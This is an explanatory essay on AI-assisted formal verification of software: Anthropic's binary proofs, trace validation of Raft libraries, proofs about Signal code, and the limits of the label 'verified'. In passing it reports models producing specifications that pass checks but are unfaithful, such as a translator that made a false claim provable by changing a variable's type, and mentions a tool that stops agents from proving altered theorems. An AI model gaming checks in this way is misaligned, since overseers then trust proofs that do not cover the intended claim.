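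Rocq's kernel can't check whether the real processor and the real Linux behave as modeled. Anthropic is publishing the trusted components that weren't already public and the specifications it could not prove, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs. To prove that an instruction writes to memory safely, the model must show that the address is always inside the intended buffer. If it can't, either the proof lacks a step or some input overflows the buffer. OpenNET reports hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found. A theorem about a patched program does not cover the version people had been running, and the proofs Anthropic is publishing are for the programs that needed no changes.

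The proofs treat each program as a single-threaded, statically linked file with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor with no hardware faults. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proved programs use a simpler C library, musl. Although the proofs don't prove anything about the common build, they are good evidence about it, because many bugs in the source code would appear in both builds.

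Leip works for Zellic, a security firm that is developing a framework for x86 programs, which are much harder to work with than RISC-V programs. For example, the glibc version of the string comparison function `strcmp` used on Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

### Properties that can be stated once

Nearly every program should run without memory errors, so one statement of that property works for almost all of them, but requirements about what a program should do vary from program to program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behavior that breaks a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a web shop that accepts the same voucher twice doesn't crash. To prove that the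 shop never does this, someone first has to write down the rule that a voucher can be used only once.

Category Labs had to write such a rule for a blockchain system. It requires every transaction the network accepts to be able to pay at least its processing fees when executed. In July 2025, proving this about a model of the system took four person-weeks of manual work. Category Labs now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof, but the rule is of little use for other kinds of programs.

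Some projects base their functional specification on an existing source instead of writing one from scratch. Anthropic's team proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from Rocq into Lean. A tool used the Rocq source to generate the theorem that each translation had to satisfy, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications by hand. This works for translation because the original defines what the result should mean, but any error in the original carries over.

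Another part of Anthropic's work used an existing program as the reference. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard implementation. The proof can't show that this description is accurate, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 differences as known edge cases.

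Where there is nothing to borrow, people have to help write the specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of Signal's messaging code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. An agent wrote the Lean specifications with human guidance. Other agents wrote the proofs, which were accepted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specification. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on some 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the model of the ARM processor. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole library.

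| Origin of the statement | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fuzz tests | 239 harnesses | Wrong results that cause no crash |
| Published standard | zlib in the Linux kernel | The translation of the standard into logic |
| Reference program | Python interpreter | Behavior that the comparison never reached |
| Source to be translated | Rocq textbook in Lean | Errors already in the source |
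| Written for the program | Signal, blockchain fees | Requirements that nobody thought of |

### Checking a model against recorded runs

Proofs about single-threaded programs do not cover systems of several computers running at once and exchanging messages. For these, engineers usually prove properties of a simplified model, then have to show that the model matches the software. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, did this for two widely used libraries, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp.

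The Raft protocol keeps copies of the same log on several servers. The servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and the leader decides what enters the log. Researchers proved the protocol correct years ago, yet Antithesis reported earlier in 2026 that it kept finding bugs in every major implementation it tested. Implementations depart from the published protocol to run faster or add features. The etcd library, for instance, deliberately uses a different procedure for adding and removing servers.

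Claude Fable 5.2 read the code of each library and wrote a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its possible states and the permitted steps between them. Antithesis then compared the models with the software by trace validation, which in outline works as follows:

1. Programmers add logging to the real software, so that each important event leaves a record, such as "server A votes for B in term 4".
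2. They run the software under many conditions and save the records of each run as a trace.
3. A tool starts from the model's initial states and reads the first record. It keeps every state that the model can reach by a permitted step and that agrees with the record. It then does the same for the next record. Several states may fit, because the log doesn't record everything.
4. If at least one state is left after the last record, the model allows the run. If the tool runs out of states earlier, the software did something that the model forbids.
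5. An engineer or an AI agent then finds out whether the software, the model or the logging is wrong.

Raft allows each server one vote per term. Suppose a trace shows that server A votes for B in term 4, restarts, and then votes for C in the same term. If the specification keeps A's vote through a restart, no permitted step matches the second vote, and the mismatch leads the engineer to a bug that could elect two leaders. If the specification also loses the vote on restart, the trace passes, but the attempt to prove that each term has at most one leader fails because the specification allows two.

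Traces and proofs therefore catch opposite mistakes. A specification that forbids too much makes the proof easy but conflicts with recorded runs, while one that allows too much fits every run but fails the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) uses a result from the SysMoBench benchmark to show what using only one of these checks can miss. Asked for a specification of etcd's Raft library, Claude returned essentially the one from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading language models, such specifications scored almost 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

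Antithesis alternated between testing, model checking and attempts at proof. Each of these exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team fixed both until every test run fitted the model and the proofs succeeded. The final proofs cover three properties from the Raft literature:

- Election safety: each term has at most one leader.
- Leader completeness: every later leader has all the entries that the servers have already committed.
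- State-machine safety: no two servers apply different entries at the same position in the log.

People reviewed these properties by hand and decided which features to model.

The proofs cover every run of the model, but only the recorded runs connect the model to the software. If the software departs from its model in one run out of 10,000, then 10,000 independent test runs have about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of missing the departure. Good testing tools should do better because they deliberately look for rare situations, but they can't reduce the risk to zero. Trace validation also misses anything that the log doesn't record and the team didn't model. Antithesis therefore says the proofs are about the libraries' designs, within the modelled features and with the fixes applied.

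### What does "verified" cover?

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that specification and modelling are the hard part now that proofs take little effort to produce. If a language model writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, both can be wrong without any warning.

They take an example from another benchmark, FaithformBench, in which a translator was given a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). In its Lean version, the translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim becomes provable. They also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in 89.5% of cases but were faithful in only 60.5%.

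For proofs about code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program mechanically, with fixed rules, instead of relying on a language model's interpretation of it. An error in such a translator can be serious too, but repairing one rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. Their company, Runtime Verification, works this way. Its *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes tools that extract Rust programs into Lean. Where the tools don't support a feature, engineers model that part by hand and add assertions that the compiler checks against the original. A precaution that takes less work is to run the program and an executable model on the same inputs and compare the results.

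Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but objects to calling software "verified". A reader can reproduce a bug that a tester reports, but to find out what "formally verified" means for a given system, the reader would have to study its definitions, its models and the proof tool. Keles wants people to stop calling software verified and to name the properties they have proved, along with the proof's assumptions. Older projects such as the seL4 microkernel earned trust through peer review and years of use, and they still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, which is far more than reviewers can examine in that way.

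Zellic's announcement shows why the list matters. It describes a proof that covers an x86 program "end to end", from the moment Linux starts it. The theorem guarantees that any run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. However, the theorem still holds if the program crashes or gets stuck before that point, and it assumes one particular processor. Leip states these limits, but a reader who saw only the headline would not guess them. Sometimes an outsider has to compile the list. The Ethereum Foundation compared the announcement of a verified system called SP1 with its Lean code and catalogued what the code proves and assumes. The announcement had listed unusual assumptions, such as the correctness of the mechanism that joins proofs about separate parts.

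Failures can also start outside what the specification describes. Runtime Verification analysed the April 2026 attack on the KelpDAO bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The attackers caused a loss of $292 million by compromising the operations around the audited components on the blockchain, all of which had performed exactly as specified.

Tolmach and Klaus accept the usual reply that formalizing a program finds real bugs even if the specification is imperfect. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code and had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's toolkits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) describes a similar experience at Category Labs, where leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but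 found them when they had to construct proofs. To construct a proof, the model must account for every case, including those a reviewer could skip.

This reply is convincing for finding bugs but not for ruling them out. Anyone can confirm a suspected bug by running the program, so a faulty specification wastes at most some effort. A proof that no bug exists can't be checked this way, and a faulty specification can make it worthless. Much of the disagreement disappears once people say whether they are claiming to find bugs or to rule them out.

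Nearly all these reports come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic and Google sell the models, while Theorem, Zellic and Antithesis sell verification, security or testing. Runtime Verification sells the expert modelling that it considers the bottleneck. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists recent announcements from three more companies. Published proofs reduce the need to trust these companies, but only for what a proof assistant can check.

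### How well do people review specifications?

All these safeguards end with a person reading and approving a statement. Software can then protect the statement. Axiom, another company in the field, uses a tool called the Lean comparator to make sure that its agents prove the intended theorem and not an altered one.

No one seems to have published an experiment that measures how many errors planted in machine-written software specifications are found by reviewers. The indirect evidence, such as the faulty human-written references in CLEVER, is discouraging. Language models are not a safe substitute for human reviewers. In one study of Rust specifications, cited by Tolmach and Klaus, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

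Such an experiment would need to vary the length of the specification. The theorem about fuzz tests fits on one line, although the machine model behind it is much longer. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would probably be much harder to review, since vetting a single airline's refund rules took several hours. The experiment should also compare ways of presenting a specification. Keles's point about bug reports suggests that people judge concrete behavior more easily than formulas. A reviewer might overlook a missing condition in a definition of forward secrecy but notice it at once in an example where a thief reads last week's messages. Fedorin (2026) writes in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so better languages alone probably won't solve the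 problem.
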